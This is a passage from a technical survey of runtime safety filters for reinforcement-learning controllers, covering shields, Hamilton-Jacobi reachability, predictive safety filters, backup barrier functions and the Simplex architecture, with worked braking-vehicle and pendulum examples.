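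The method can also enforce rules that depend on past commands. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a 100-litre hot-water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each switch. The water level alone does not determine whether a command breaks this rule, so they add the valve's recent history to the state. The resulting game has 602 states. Its solution forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres. It also keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed can drain 3 litres.

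A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace an unsafe action after the agent has chosen it. Replacement also works for a policy that is already trained. Even if designers penalise the agent for proposing unsafe actions during training, the final policy may still propose some, so Alshiekh and colleagues require the shield to stay in place after training.

They prove that the shield can always offer an action and that the rules hold throughout training and use. The proof assumes a conservative model, meaning one that allows everything the real environment can do. The model may be coarse and omit details irrelevant to safety, which keeps the game small. However, the construction counts the game as won once the environment does something the model excludes. From then on, every action leads to a winning state, so the shield allows any action. If the tank's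 inflow rose to 3 litres per second and the observed level contradicted the model, the shield would stop restricting actions when the tank was most likely to overflow.

A second theorem establishes that the shield interferes as little as possible. For every action it forbids, there is an environment consistent with the model and all observations so far in which the action could lead to a violation that no later action can rule out. The real environment may be more benign than that one, so a coarser model generally means more interference.

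### Shields that limit risk

Worst-case reasoning keeps the robot out of cell 2 even if gusts are rare. Probabilistic shields instead use the probabilities of the environment's moves, and forbid an action if the risk of a later violation exceeds a threshold. Suppose a full-strength gust comes in one step out of ten. A robot that enters cell 2 and always moves away from the pit then has a 1.1% chance of falling in before it gets back to cell 3. With a 2% threshold, the shield would let the robot stay in cell 3, even though the next gust would push it into cell 2.

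Such a threshold limits the risk of each decision, but the risk over the whole run can grow well beyond it. If the policy always chooses to stay in cell 3, and the shield picks the least risky action whenever no action has a risk below the threshold, the probability that the robot has fallen into the pit is about two thirds after 100 visits to cell 2.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports results from a small grid world in which the agent can slip into lava. Across five training runs per setting, shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 allowed a few violations. An agent without a shield also learned to collect a reasonable reward, but kept violating the safety rule throughout training. For a world with an adversary, the paper sets the threshold to zero, which gives the worst-case shield.

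### The reachability value function

When positions and speeds vary continuously, the safe states cannot be listed individually, so Hamilton-Jacobi reachability represents the safe set with a function. Let c(x) be the safety margin of state x, negative if x is forbidden, for instance the signed distance to the boundary of the forbidden set. The reachability value function V(x) is the smallest margin along the machine's trajectory from x when the controller acts to maximize that smallest margin and the disturbance acts to minimize it. The machine can stay safe forever from x exactly when V(x) ≥ 0.

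For the vehicle that approaches a wall and can brake at 2 m/s², the margin is the distance d to the wall. V is the braking barrier, which equals d − v²/4 when the vehicle moves forward and d otherwise. For most machines, V has no such formula and must be computed numerically.

In discrete time, with the next state F(x, u, d) depending on the command u and the disturbance d, the computation repeats one update:

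V₀(x) = c(x)

V_(n+1)(x) = min{ c(x), max_u min_d V_n(F(x, u, d)) }

Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, use this recursion, which they write backwards from a final time. V_n(x) is the smallest margin over the next n steps, so the states with V_n ≥ 0 are those that survive n rounds of deletion. Because the minimum over d comes after the maximum over u, the disturbance may depend on the command. If the values converge, the limit satisfies the fixed-point equation

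V(x) = min{ c(x), max_u min_d V(F(x, u, d)) }

If V(x) ≥ 0, the equation implies that c(x) ≥ 0, so the machine is not in a forbidden state. The equation also implies that some command keeps V at or above V(x) at the next state, whatever the disturbance. The same argument applies at that state, so choosing such a command at every step keeps the machine out of forbidden states.

The values V_n approach V from above, so stopping the computation early makes the set too large. For example, the vehicle needs 16 m to stop from 8 m/s, so it will hit the wall if it starts braking 7.5 m away. A computation that covers only one second still classifies this state as safe, because full braking takes the vehicle 7 m in that second, which leaves a margin of half a metre.

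The starting values also matter, because the fixed-point equation has other solutions. For example, a constant below the lowest value of c solves it and would make every state unsafe. A common remedy is to discount the future slightly, which guarantees convergence from any starting values. *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations* (2019) warns that discounting can make convergence very slow, and that a loose stopping criterion can then give a wrong result.

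In continuous time, the fixed-point equation becomes a partial differential equation:

0 = min{ c(x) − V(x), max_u min_d ∇V(x)·f(x, u, d) }

Neither term can be negative, and at every state at least one is zero. V therefore never exceeds the current margin, and it never decreases under the best command. When the vehicle approaches the wall, V is below d and full braking holds V constant, so the second term is zero. When the vehicle backs away, V equals d and increases with it, so the first term is zero.

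V often has kinks where ∇V does not exist. For a car heading straight for a pole, swerving left and swerving right may be equally good, and the slope of V differs between the two sides. Mathematicians therefore use viscosity solutions, which are generalized solutions that need not be differentiable everywhere. Wabersich and colleagues, who treat the case without disturbance, note that the finite-horizon and discounted versions of V are differentiable almost everywhere if c and the equation of motion are Lipschitz continuous.

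### Overriding only at the boundary

The simplest filter passes every admissible command while V(x) > 0. When V reaches zero, it applies the command that maximises the rate of change of V. Control theorists call this filter least restrictive because it overrides the policy only at the last moment at which safety is still possible. A digital version passes a proposed command if V is non-negative at every next state that the disturbance could produce.

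Hsu and colleagues prove that the best policy behind such a filter performs as well as the best controller that meets the safety requirement by itself. A designer can therefore train the policy for the task alone, with the filter in the loop. The result holds for a filter that uses the exact largest safe set, and it does not guarantee that training will find the best policy.

In the braking example, this filter and a CBF filter with the braking barrier have the same safe set, but they act on the policy differently. If the policy holds 4 m/s, the least restrictive filter does nothing until the vehicle is 4 m from the wall, then abruptly applies the full 2 m/s² of braking. The CBF filter, with a gain of 1 per second, starts braking gradually at 8 m.

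A disturbance makes the abruptness worse. If the brakes deliver between 80% and 120% of the commanded force, the worst-case deceleration is 1.6 m/s². Then V = d − v²/3.2 for a vehicle moving forward, and the filter has to act at 5 m instead of 4 m. If the brakes actually deliver 2 m/s², full braking makes V rise at a rate of v/4, so the filter releases the brakes. The policy then holds the vehicle's speed, and V falls at a rate of v until the filter brakes again. The filter has to brake 80% of the time to keep V near zero, which gives an average deceleration of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 m/s². The vehicle therefore stops as if it had the weakest brakes the model allows, while the command switches rapidly between zero and full force.

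A designer can combine the largest safe set with gradual intervention. Wherever V is differentiable in the safe set, some command keeps V from decreasing, so V satisfies the CBF inequality there and can replace h in the quadratic program.

### What the guarantee assumes

Wabersich and colleagues state the theorem for known equations of motion without disturbance. The states with V ≥ 0 form the largest control invariant set inside the constraint set. The states with V ≥ ε also form a control invariant set for every ε ≥ 0, so the designer can adjust the safety margin by changing ε. With disturbances, the corresponding set is the largest one that some controller can keep invariant against every disturbance in the model. As with other filters, the guarantee also depends on an accurate state estimate.

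The theorem applies to the exact V, but a computer calculates V only at grid points and interpolates between them. For their inverted pendulum, Wabersich and colleagues used 101 × 201 points and a horizon of 2.5 seconds, and the computation took about a minute on a laptop. They set the filter to intervene at V = 0.02 instead of zero to allow for numerical error. This made the safe set slightly smaller, and a predictive filter with a 20-step horizon had a larger one.

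A margin of this kind is sensible, but even a proven bound on the error is not enough to prove invariance. Suppose the computed function differs from V by at most e at every state. Then any state with a computed value of at least e is safe, but the filter also uses the computed function to choose its fallback command. In discrete time, the command that is best according to that function may lose up to 2e of the true margin in a single step, and over many steps the loss can use up any margin. To restore the proof, one has to check that at every state where the computed function is non-negative, the constraint holds and some command keeps the function non-negative against every disturbance. Learned certificates need the same verification.

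Another way to get a proof is to treat each box of the grid as one state of a safety game and let the environment choose, at every step, where in the box the machine is. This makes the model conservative by construction, but it can be too conservative to be useful. Suppose the boxes are 1 m/s wide in speed, the steps last 0.1 s, and full braking reduces the speed by 0.2 m/s per step. A vehicle whose speed is in the box from 0 to 1 m/s may still be in that box after a step, so the environment can keep it there forever. The vehicle is then never guaranteed to stop, and no state in which it moves towards the wall counts as safe. Finer boxes avoid this but require more computation.

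### The cost of a grid

With 100 points per axis and 4 bytes per point, a four-dimensional grid takes 0.4 GB and a six-dimensional grid takes 4 TB. Each added dimension multiplies the memory by 100, and every update visits all the points. *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems* (Chen and Tomlin, 2015) puts the practical limit at about five dimensions. Faster computers raise this limit only slowly. A filter for a drone may need ten or twelve dimensions for position, velocity, orientation and angular velocity.

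Nearly all of the computation happens before the machine starts. At runtime, the filter only looks up values and compares a few commands.

### Splitting the system

Some machines consist of subsystems whose motion can be computed separately. *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (Chen, Herbert and colleagues, 2016) covers subsystems that share states and commands, as long as neither depends on the other's remaining states. Its first example is a car that drives at constant speed and steers by its turn rate. The car's east-west position and heading form one subsystem, and its north-south position and heading form the other.

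Suppose the car must avoid a square obstacle. The square is where a north-south strip and an east-west strip overlap, so the car is clear of it at a given instant if it is outside at least one of the strips. Steering that keeps the car out of one strip is therefore enough, regardless of the other subsystem's state. The car cannot avoid being in the square at that instant exactly when no steering would keep it out of the north-south strip and none would keep it out of the east-west strip. With 251 points per axis, this decomposition reduced the computation from about 80 minutes to about 30 seconds.

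But a filter needs the states from which the car cannot avoid entering the square at some time within the horizon. Chen and colleagues combine the results for all instants and state a theorem that this finds every such state if the result for every instant is non-empty. A counterexample is a point that moves to the right at between 1 and 2 m/s and must not enter the interval from 0 to 1 m or the region beyond 10 m. If it starts 1.5 m before the interval, it enters the interval within 1.5 s whatever its speed. But there is no instant at which it is inside for all speeds, because up to 1.25 s the slowest trajectory has not arrived, and after that the fastest has left. The method therefore misses this starting state, even though the region beyond 10 m makes the result non-empty at every instant.

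The error is dangerous because a filter would treat the missed state as safe. For the car, Chen and colleagues also computed the set directly and report no additional error. A cautious designer can instead classify a state as safe only if one subsystem alone can stay out of its strip for the whole horizon. This test is always sound, but it does not account for manoeuvres in which the car crosses one strip while outside the other.

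A car that must stay inside a square room, however, has to respect the limits of both subsystems at once, and these may require opposite steering, much as the wall and the following vehicle required incompatible accelerations. If subsystems share a command, combining their separate safe sets can therefore include unsafe states, known as leaking corners. *Threshold Strategy for a Leaking Corner-Free Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability with Decomposed Computations* (He, Mariappan and colleagues, 2025) attributes them to inconsistent controls between the subsystems and proposes a way to remove them.

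If the subsystems share no commands and any common states evolve on their own, the combination is exact for the room as well. If a disturbance acts on both subsystems, a combination that was exact without it remains safe but becomes conservative. The computation assumes the worst-case wind for each subsystem separately, although a real gust may be unable to produce both worst cases at once.

Chen and colleagues' largest computations use two drone models. The first has six dimensions and splits into two four-dimensional subsystems that share the drone's tilt and its thrust commands. They used it to compute the states from which the drone cannot avoid a box-shaped obstacle. The results for single instants are exact up to grid error, but the set for the whole horizon relies on the faulty theorem, and checking it with a direct six-dimensional computation was infeasible. The second model has ten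 dimensions and splits into parts with four, four and two dimensions that share nothing. At 100 points per axis, the parts together need about 0.8 GB, while the full grid would need 400 billion GB. Chen and colleagues used this model to compute the states from which the drone can reach a target despite wind, which is not a safe set. Their theory would also give the exact safe set for keeping the drone inside a room, because each part has its own command and disturbance.

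Linear systems can also be split approximately. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) describes a method that transforms the state, analyses the subsystems separately and intersects the results. The intersection contains every dangerous state and some harmless ones, so the guarantee still holds. For nonlinear systems that cannot be split, researchers often train a neural network to approximate V, but the theorem does not apply until someone has verified the network.

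## Filters that plan a safe continuation

A grid-based filter stores an answer for every state the machine might visit, but at any moment it needs only the answer for the current state. A predictive safety filter computes that answer while the machine is running. It searches for a sequence of commands that takes the machine to a small set of states already known to be safe, with the first command as close as possible to the proposed one. If it finds such a plan, it applies the first command and plans again at the next step. The technique comes from model predictive control, in which a controller repeatedly optimises a plan over a short horizon and executes only its beginning.

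### The planning problem

Let F(x, u) be the next state in a discrete-time model, and let u_des be the policy's proposal. At each step, a filter with a horizon of N steps solves

minimize ‖u_0 − u_des‖ over the commands u_0, …, u_(N−1)

subject to

- x_0 = x, the current state, and x_(i+1) = F(x_i, u_i)
- x_i in the constraint set and u_i in U, for i = 0, …, N−1
- x_N in the terminal set S_f

Only the first command appears in the objective. The others have to exist, but their values do not matter because the filter will probably never use them.

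The vehicle that can brake at 2 m/s² is 5 m from the wall and moving at 4 m/s when the policy commands an acceleration of 1 m/s². The predictive filter has a horizon of five half-second steps, and its terminal set is standstill in front of the wall. The closest command that still leaves a plan for reaching the terminal set is to brake at 1 m/s². The plan then brakes at 2 m/s² for three steps and at 1 m/s² for the last one, which brings the vehicle to rest exactly at the wall. In the same state, the control barrier function filter with a gain of 1 per second braked at 1.5 m/s². The predictive filter can brake more gently because it does not limit how fast the margin may shrink.

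### Recursive feasibility

The filter needs recursive feasibility, which means that if the planning problem has a solution now, it has one at every later step. Otherwise, the filter could accept a command now and find no plan at the next step. Recursive feasibility depends on the terminal set S_f, which must be a safe set with a known terminal controller that keeps the state in it using only commands in U.

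Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, give the standard argument, which builds the next plan out of the current one.

1. Suppose the plan u_0, …, u_(N−1) takes the machine through x_1, …, x_N. The filter applies u_0 and, if the model is exact, the machine arrives at x_1.
2. Drop u_0 from the plan and append the terminal controller's command at x_N.
3. The new plan visits x_2, …, x_N and one further state. The states up to x_(N−1) satisfy the constraints because they did so in the old plan, and x_N does because S_f lies inside the constraint set. The further state is in S_f because the terminal controller keeps it there.

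The shifted plan therefore meets every requirement, so the solver returns either that plan or one closer to the new proposal. By induction, a valid plan exists at every step. Every state the machine visits is the first state of a valid plan, so the machine always satisfies the constraints. The filter's safe set, which is the set of states from which a valid plan exists, is thus forward invariant.

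In the example, the vehicle is at 3.125 m and moving at 3.5 m/s after the first step. The shifted plan consists of the remaining four braking commands followed by a zero command, which keeps the vehicle at rest.

### Why a small terminal set is enough

Only the plan's final state has to be in the terminal set, and the system has N steps to get there. The vehicle's terminal set contains only stationary states, but the filter can handle a moving vehicle if it can plan a safe stop within N steps. Lengthening the horizon never shrinks the set of states the filter can handle, because the terminal controller can extend any plan by a step.

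The horizon limits what the filter permits. The vehicle loses at most 1 m/s per step and must be at rest after five steps, so its speed after the first step can't exceed 4 m/s, even if the wall is 100 m away. A horizon of 20 steps raises this limit to 19 m/s. A larger terminal set would also raise it. With the largest safe set as the terminal set, a horizon of one step would be enough, but the designer would then have to compute the largest safe set after all.

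A suitable way to end a plan depends on the machine. A fixed-wing drone cannot stop in the air, so its plans might end in a circling pattern. For a machine with an equilibrium, Wabersich and Zeilinger describe a general method. The designer linearises the model at the equilibrium and uses convex optimisation to find a linear controller and a large ellipsoid that the controller keeps invariant. The designer then checks the ellipsoid against the nonlinear model and shrinks it until it passes.

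### Planning with a learned model

The shifted plan works because the machine reaches x_1 exactly, but when the model is learned from data, the machine reaches only a state near x_1. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, extend the filter to handle this error. They assume that the real machine follows a model of known form whose parameters are fixed but unknown. They use data to infer a probability distribution over the parameters, and the filter plans with the mean of that distribution.

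The proof needs a bound on the resulting error, so the designer must supply a set of possible one-step errors for every state and command. With probability at least p, the actual errors must lie in their sets at all time steps. The sets are smaller where there is more data. The filter requires the error set for every planned state and command to stay within a fixed size. Plans therefore avoid regions where the model is poor, and these regions shrink as more data are collected.

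Wabersich and Zeilinger also assume that small errors can be corrected. Some tracking controller must be able to steer the machine back towards any planned trajectory, reducing a measure of the squared deviation by a factor ρ < 1 at each step. The deviation then shrinks by √ρ per step, up to a constant. This controller has to exist, but the filter never uses it.

The filter then tightens the constraints along the plan. Scale each state constraint so that it reads a·x ≤ 1. The i-th planned state must satisfy

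a·x_i ≤ 1 − ε_i, with ε_0 = 0 and ε_(i+1) = ε_i + ε(√ρ)^i

where ε is a design parameter. Each increment leaves just enough room for the effect of one new error. Suppose the machine misses x_1 by a small amount. Following the rest of the old plan with the tracking controller gives a new plan, whose i-th state is close to the old plan's state i + 1. The gap between them shrinks as (√ρ)^i, and if the original error was small enough, it changes a·x by at most ε(√ρ)^i. The new state therefore satisfies

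a·x ≤ (1 − ε_(i+1)) + ε(√ρ)^i = 1 − ε_i

which is what the filter requires of it. The same calculation works for the limits on the commands, the terminal set and the allowed size of the error sets.

One can picture the possible deviations as a tube around the plan. The tightened constraints keep this tube within the real limits. Other predictive controllers compute such a tube explicitly, but Wabersich and Zeilinger consider the tightening in those methods harder to compute or more conservative.

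Their terminal set must meet a weaker condition than the one above. The terminal controller must satisfy the constraints forever from any state in the set, but the state may leave the set. The filter then cannot extend the old plan by a step, so the proof guarantees only a plan of N − 1 steps. If the solver finds no plan of full length, the filter looks for one with N − 1 steps, then N − 2, and so on. After N steps without a full-length plan, the machine has reached the terminal set and the terminal controller takes over. As soon as a full-length plan exists again, the filter returns to normal operation.

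By the theorem, for every ε there is an error bound ê such that the machine satisfies all constraints at all times with probability at least p, provided the allowed errors are no larger than ê and the filter finds a plan at the start. Probability enters the proof only because the errors stay in their sets with probability at least p. As long as they do, the argument is deterministic.

This guarantee covers the whole run, while the threshold of a probabilistic shield limits the risk of each decision. This is possible because the unknown parameters are fixed, so if the error sets are correct, they remain correct throughout the run. If the machine also received a new random push of unlimited size at every step, one would eventually be too large for any controller to correct.

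### The pendulum example

Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the filter on a simulated pendulum that had to learn to swing from hanging (0°) to upright (180°). The angle had to stay between −60° and 185°, so the pendulum could overshoot upright by no more than 5°. The motor could exert at most 0.6 N·m, less than the 0.74 N·m gravity exerts on a horizontal pendulum, so the policy had to build up momentum. The policy applied full torque in one direction and then in the other, and learned only when to switch.

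At first, the filter had data only from around the hanging position. It planned one second ahead, in 20 steps of 0.05 seconds. Its terminal set contained angles within 30° of hanging and speeds up to 30° per second, with the motor off, so every full-length plan had to bring the pendulum back near the hanging position within a second. This set is not invariant, but a pendulum that leaves it at 30° and 30° per second swings to less than 31°, far from the limit of −60° on the other side.

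After eight episodes, about 30 seconds in all, the policy brought the pendulum upright without ever violating the limits. The filter intervened less often as the model improved. The same policy without the filter violated the limits.

The example illustrates the algorithm better than it does the theorem. The proof contains formulas for ê, but Wabersich and Zeilinger chose the tightening by trying values in random simulations. They based the error sets on the standard deviation of the model's predictions and did not report a value of p for them. The theorem also assumes that some choice of parameters makes the model exact, but none does here, because the model consists of odd powers up to the fifth and the real pendulum's equation contains a sine. Schoellig and colleagues warn that the error bounds of this kind of regression are overconfident if the chosen functions cannot represent the machine.

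### Recovering after the plan is lost

The theorem does not apply if the machine starts outside the feasible set or if a larger disturbance than expected pushes it out. In either case, the planning problem has no solution, so the filter cannot compute a command.

A common remedy is to soften the constraints. Each planned state may violate its constraints by a slack ξ_i ≥ 0, and the filter first finds the plan with the smallest total slack. Among the commands that need no more than this total, it then chooses the one closest to the proposal. Such a plan always exists, but it may not lead back to safety. If a violation lies in the middle of the plan, the shifted plan contains the same violation one step earlier, with the same total slack, so the total need not fall over time.

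Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) make two changes that force the plan's slack to fall. First, they require the i-th planned state to satisfy its constraints with a margin Δ_i that grows along the plan. When the plan shifts, each state moves one place earlier in the plan, where the required margin is smaller, so its slack shrinks by the difference. Second, they replace the terminal set with a terminal barrier function h_f, which is at most zero on that set and which some command can always reduce in a region around it. The terminal slack ξ_N is the amount by which h_f exceeds zero at the end of the plan, so appending such a command reduces ξ_N.

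The smallest achievable total is the predictive barrier function:

h_PB(x) = min { α_f ξ_N + ‖ξ_0‖ + … + ‖ξ_(N−1)‖ }

It is zero where some plan satisfies all the tightened constraints and positive elsewhere, so its sign is the opposite of the usual one for h. The weight α_f must be large because, when the plan shifts, its old end state becomes an ordinary planned state and may add a new violation, which the decrease in the terminal term must outweigh. The proof gives a sufficient value, which is the largest possible violation in the region around the terminal set divided by the smallest possible decrease of the terminal slack at states in that region that violate the tightened constraints.

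Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that, with these changes, h_PB is a discrete-time control barrier function on a region larger than the feasible set. The set where h_PB is zero is therefore forward invariant and asymptotically stable. A machine that starts elsewhere in the region converges to this set, provided the model is exact and no further disturbances occur. This set lies inside the original filter's feasible set, so the machine returns to states where the original guarantee holds.

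The more demanding example is a model of a car that travels at about 5 m/s and should stay within 2 m of a centre line. With a horizon of 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds, every simulated run from the extreme points of the recovery region converged to the safe set.

The theorem does not limit how long the recovery takes or how far the machine strays in the meantime. This is acceptable for a limit with some margin beyond it, such as a temperature or a distance from a lane marking, but the theorem is of little use when the limit is a wall. When the model vehicle was three metres from the wall and moving towards it at 4 m/s, it could recover only by travelling at least a metre past the wall's surface and then reversing.

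The filter must now solve two optimisation problems per step. The first depends only on the state, so the filter can solve it while the policy is still computing its proposal. Because h_PB is continuous, a designer could also train a neural network to approximate it and reduce the filter to a one-step check, but the proof does not cover the approximation.

### Simulating a backup policy

Optimising a plan at every step takes a lot of computation. Model predictive shielding, which Schoellig and colleagues describe as a simulation-based variant of the predictive filter, replaces the optimisation with a single simulation of a fixed backup policy supplied by the designer. The filter predicts the state that the proposed command would lead to and simulates the backup policy from there. If the simulated trajectory satisfies the constraints and ends in a set where the backup policy keeps the system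 safe, the filter passes the proposed command. Otherwise, it applies the backup policy for that step.

A filter with a working fallback accepts only commands that leave its backup policy available at the next step. If the backup policy has a machine-checked proof, the guarantee extends beyond the simulated horizon without a separate analysis of the terminal set.

With full braking as the backup policy, the shield would reject the request to accelerate when the vehicle is 5 m from the wall and moving at 4 m/s, because half a second later it would be 2.9 m away at 4.5 m/s and would need just over 5 m to stop. The shield can only choose between the proposal and the backup, so it brakes at 2 m/s², where the predictive filter braked at 1 m/s². It also cannot find escapes that the backup policy doesn't attempt. If the vehicle could steer around an obstacle but couldn't stop in time, a shield whose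 backup policy only brakes would treat the state as unsafe.

### Backup control barrier functions

A backup control barrier function uses the same simulation but corrects the command gradually. Ong, van Wijk and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSpace*, set out the construction. Let ψ(x) ≥ 0 describe the constraint set and h(x) ≥ 0 a small set that the backup policy keeps invariant. Write φ(τ, x) for the state that the machine would reach if the backup policy took over now and ran for a time τ. The safe set contains the states x for which

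ψ(φ(τ, x)) ≥ 0 for all τ from 0 to T, and h(φ(T, x)) ≥ 0

From such a state, the backup policy reaches the small set within time T without violating a constraint. The set of such states is therefore control invariant, and it contains the original small set. If the backup policy is full braking and T is long enough for the vehicle to stop, the construction reproduces the vehicle's braking barrier.

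The filter treats each point on the simulated trajectory as a separate barrier. It requires

d/dt ψ(φ(τ, x)) ≥ −α(ψ(φ(τ, x)))

and the same for h at time T. The derivative describes how the simulated future changes as the present state moves under the command u. By the chain rule it is linear in u, so the filter remains a quadratic program. To evaluate it, the filter must also compute how each point of the simulated trajectory depends on the current state. For a machine with n state variables this means simulating n² sensitivities along with the n variables themselves, which is far cheaper than a grid when n is 12. The theory requires a smooth backup policy, so a designer would have to round off the sharp transition from full braking to rest.

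A computer can check the constraints at only finitely many times τ between 0 and T. If the simulation has a point every 0.2 seconds, a drone flying at 10 m/s moves 2 m between points, so the check can miss a thin pole. Earlier work that van Wijk's group cites covers the times between points by adding a margin to each sampled constraint. *SafeSpace* itself assumes that satisfying the constraints at the sampled times is enough.

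### Combining several backup policies

A single backup policy may cover only a small part of the states from which safety is possible. Several policies, each with its own safe set, are often easier to find than one that covers more. The union of these sets is also control invariant, since every state in it has at least one backup policy that works. However, a filter that switches between the sets makes its commands jump, and one that enforces all the barrier conditions at once confines the machine to the sets' intersection.

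*SafeSpace* solves this with one additional variable. For simplicity, let h_1, …, h_p be ordinary barriers for the p sets and h_max the largest of them at the current state. The filter chooses a command u and a number ω ≥ 0, with a penalty on ω, such that for every j

ḣ_j ≥ −α(h_j) − ωρ(h_j − h_max)

where ρ is now a function that is zero at zero and positive elsewhere. For the barrier with the largest value, the last term vanishes and the ordinary condition applies. For the others, a large enough ω relaxes the condition as far as necessary. The machine can therefore leave one safe set while it is inside another. With simulated trajectories, the filter imposes a condition of this form on every sampled point of every backup policy.

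Under the theorem's assumptions, the filter is continuous and the union is forward invariant. The main assumption is that at every state in the union, some admissible command and some ω meet all the conditions at once. This holds if one command satisfies the ordinary conditions of all the sets that contain the state, but such a command may not exist. For example, the car heading straight for a pole may have one backup policy that swerves left and one that swerves right. At the last moment when both still work, no command preserves both. The car can still escape, but only with a filter that chooses one side, and such a filter is not continuous.

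*SafeSpace* simulates spacecraft with very weak actuators, for which each individual safe set is small. In one simulation, a satellite had to keep its heat shield within 80° of a given direction while the nominal controller tracked a path that repeatedly left the allowed region. The satellite could follow the path up to the edge of the region with five backup policies, each stabilising a different orientation, but not with only one. In the other, a satellite with a thrust of at most 0.00025 m/s² per axis had to avoid a debris field around the asteroid Bennu and stay within 1,225 m of the asteroid's centre. All four filters compared kept it safe, and the one that combined several backup policies followed the desired elliptical orbit most closely.

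*Steering with Contingencies* (Lishkova, Ong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same additional variable for a stricter requirement, that at least r of p alternative targets, such as landing sites, remain reachable at all times. The filter needs p + 1 constraints, so keeping at least three of ten sites reachable takes 11 constraints, even though there are 120 possible combinations of three sites.

### Reachable sets of a fail-safe manoeuvre

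A single simulated trajectory covers only one possible future, and the machine may end up somewhere else if its brakes are weaker than expected or another car changes lane. An online reachability check therefore computes the forward reachable set of a fail-safe manoeuvre and everywhere other vehicles or people could be during the same period. If the two sets never overlap and the manoeuvre ends in a safe state, the filter accepts the proposed command followed by the manoeuvre.

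Exact reachable sets are rarely computable, so the computation almost always gives a set that is too large. This preserves the guarantee but makes the filter reject some safe commands. With brakes that deliver at least 1.6 m/s², the vehicle needs at most 5 m to stop from 4 m/s, so a fail-safe stop that begins 5.5 m from the wall is safe. A simple method divides the time into intervals and assumes that the vehicle spends each interval at the highest speed it could have in that interval. With intervals of 0.5 seconds, the method gives a stopping distance of 6 m, and the filter rejects the manoeuvre. With intervals of 0.1 seconds, it gives 5.2 m, and the filter accepts the manoeuvre, but the calculation needs five times as many steps. Both versions cover the time between steps, unlike a check at sampled points.

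The filter stores the last fail-safe manoeuvre it verified. While the machine executes the first part of an accepted plan, the filter tries to verify a new fail-safe manoeuvre that would start at the end of that part. If it succeeds in time, the policy continues; otherwise, the machine carries out the stored manoeuvre. The verification must include the feedback controller that will execute the manoeuvre, because without feedback the possible deviations may grow until no manoeuvre passes.

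Whether a manoeuvre ends in a safe state may also depend on other people. For example, a car stopped on the road counts as safe only if the model includes the assumption that following traffic will stop.

### Cost, conservatism and failure

| Filter | Computation at each step | States from which it can guarantee safety |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive safety filter | Optimisation over N commands | All those from which some plan of N steps safely reaches the terminal set |
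| Model predictive shielding | One simulation of the backup policy | Those from which the backup policy safely reaches its terminal set |
| Backup control barrier function | One simulation with sensitivities, and a quadratic program | The same states as for shielding, or a union of such sets with several backup policies |
| Fail-safe reachable sets | Propagation of a set along one manoeuvre | Those from which the computed set stays clear of every obstacle |

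The predictive filter is the least conservative for a given terminal set and horizon if the model is exact, because it searches over all command sequences. Schoellig and colleagues note that this search is a quadratic program if the model is linear and the constraints and terminal set have flat faces. With a nonlinear model, however, the problem is generally non-convex, and the solver may stop at a local minimum. For example, the solver may keep improving a plan that passes an obstacle on the left when the policy's proposal would fit a plan that passes on the right.

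A locally optimal plan still satisfies the constraints, so the machine stays safe, but the filter corrects the policy more than necessary. Local minima are a more serious problem when the designer constructs the terminal set. To check that the ellipsoid is invariant under a nonlinear model, the designer must find the global maximum of a function over the ellipsoid, and Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest running a local solver from many random starting points. If all the runs miss the maximum, the designer accepts a set that is not invariant, and recursive feasibility no longer holds. The predictive barrier function is also vulnerable to local minima at runtime, since the proof of recovery compares global minima.

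A solver may also run out of time. With an exact model, the filter can then apply the next command of the previous plan, which is safe by the shifted-plan argument. With a learned model this is not enough, because the tightened constraints guarantee that a new plan exists, but that plan relies on the tracking controller to correct the latest error. Wabersich and Zeilinger present not having to construct this controller as an advantage, but without it the filter cannot compute the safe command when the solver fails. A designer who cannot guarantee the solver's running time therefore also needs an explicit tracking controller. Shielding and backup barrier functions avoid most of this problem because the length of their simulations is known in advance, and the filter can always apply the backup policy.

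Tightening can also leave the filter without a terminal set. In the pendulum example, with ρ = 0.99 and ε = 0.02, the terminal range of ±30° shrinks to about ±19° for a horizon of 20 steps. From 58 steps onwards, ε_N exceeds 1 and no state satisfies the tightened condition, so every problem is infeasible. A longer horizon would reduce the benefit of planning ahead even before that point. The infeasibility appears before the machine moves, because the theorem requires a plan at the start. In that case, Wabersich and Zeilinger advise changing the tightening or improving the model.

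## Switching to a verified controller: the Simplex architecture and machine-checked monitors

A filter that simulates its backup policy checks at every step whether that policy could still keep the system safe. If the backup policy is simple enough, the designer can verify this in advance for a whole set of states, and the filter only has to detect when the state is about to leave the set. Lui Sha described this design, the Simplex architecture, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Crenshaw (2008) summarises the paper as describing a system that switches between a high-performance and a high-assurance controller, and combines the features of the first with the safety of the second. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this design to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

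The backup policy is comparatively easy to verify because engineers design it to be simple. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of an automatic ground-collision avoidance system whose backup policy is a fixed manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull. Most of the difficulty is in the rule for when to switch.

### The switching condition

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the recoverable set R as a set of states that satisfy all constraints and from which the backup policy keeps the machine in R forever. The learned policy's command acts until the next check, so the learned policy may keep control only if the current state and every state the machine could reach before the backup policy can take over are in R. The machine is then still in R at the next check, so the backup policy always takes over from a state it can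 handle.

For the vehicle that approaches a wall and can brake at 2 m/s², R is the set d ≥ v²/4. Suppose the filter checks every T seconds and the policy accelerates at a in between. At the end of the cycle, the vehicle is at d − vT − aT²/2 and its speed is v + aT. Requiring this state to be in R gives

d − v²/4 ≥ (1 + a/2)(vT + aT²/2)

provided the vehicle is still moving forward. If a braking command would stop it within the cycle, the condition is d ≥ v²/(2|a|) instead.

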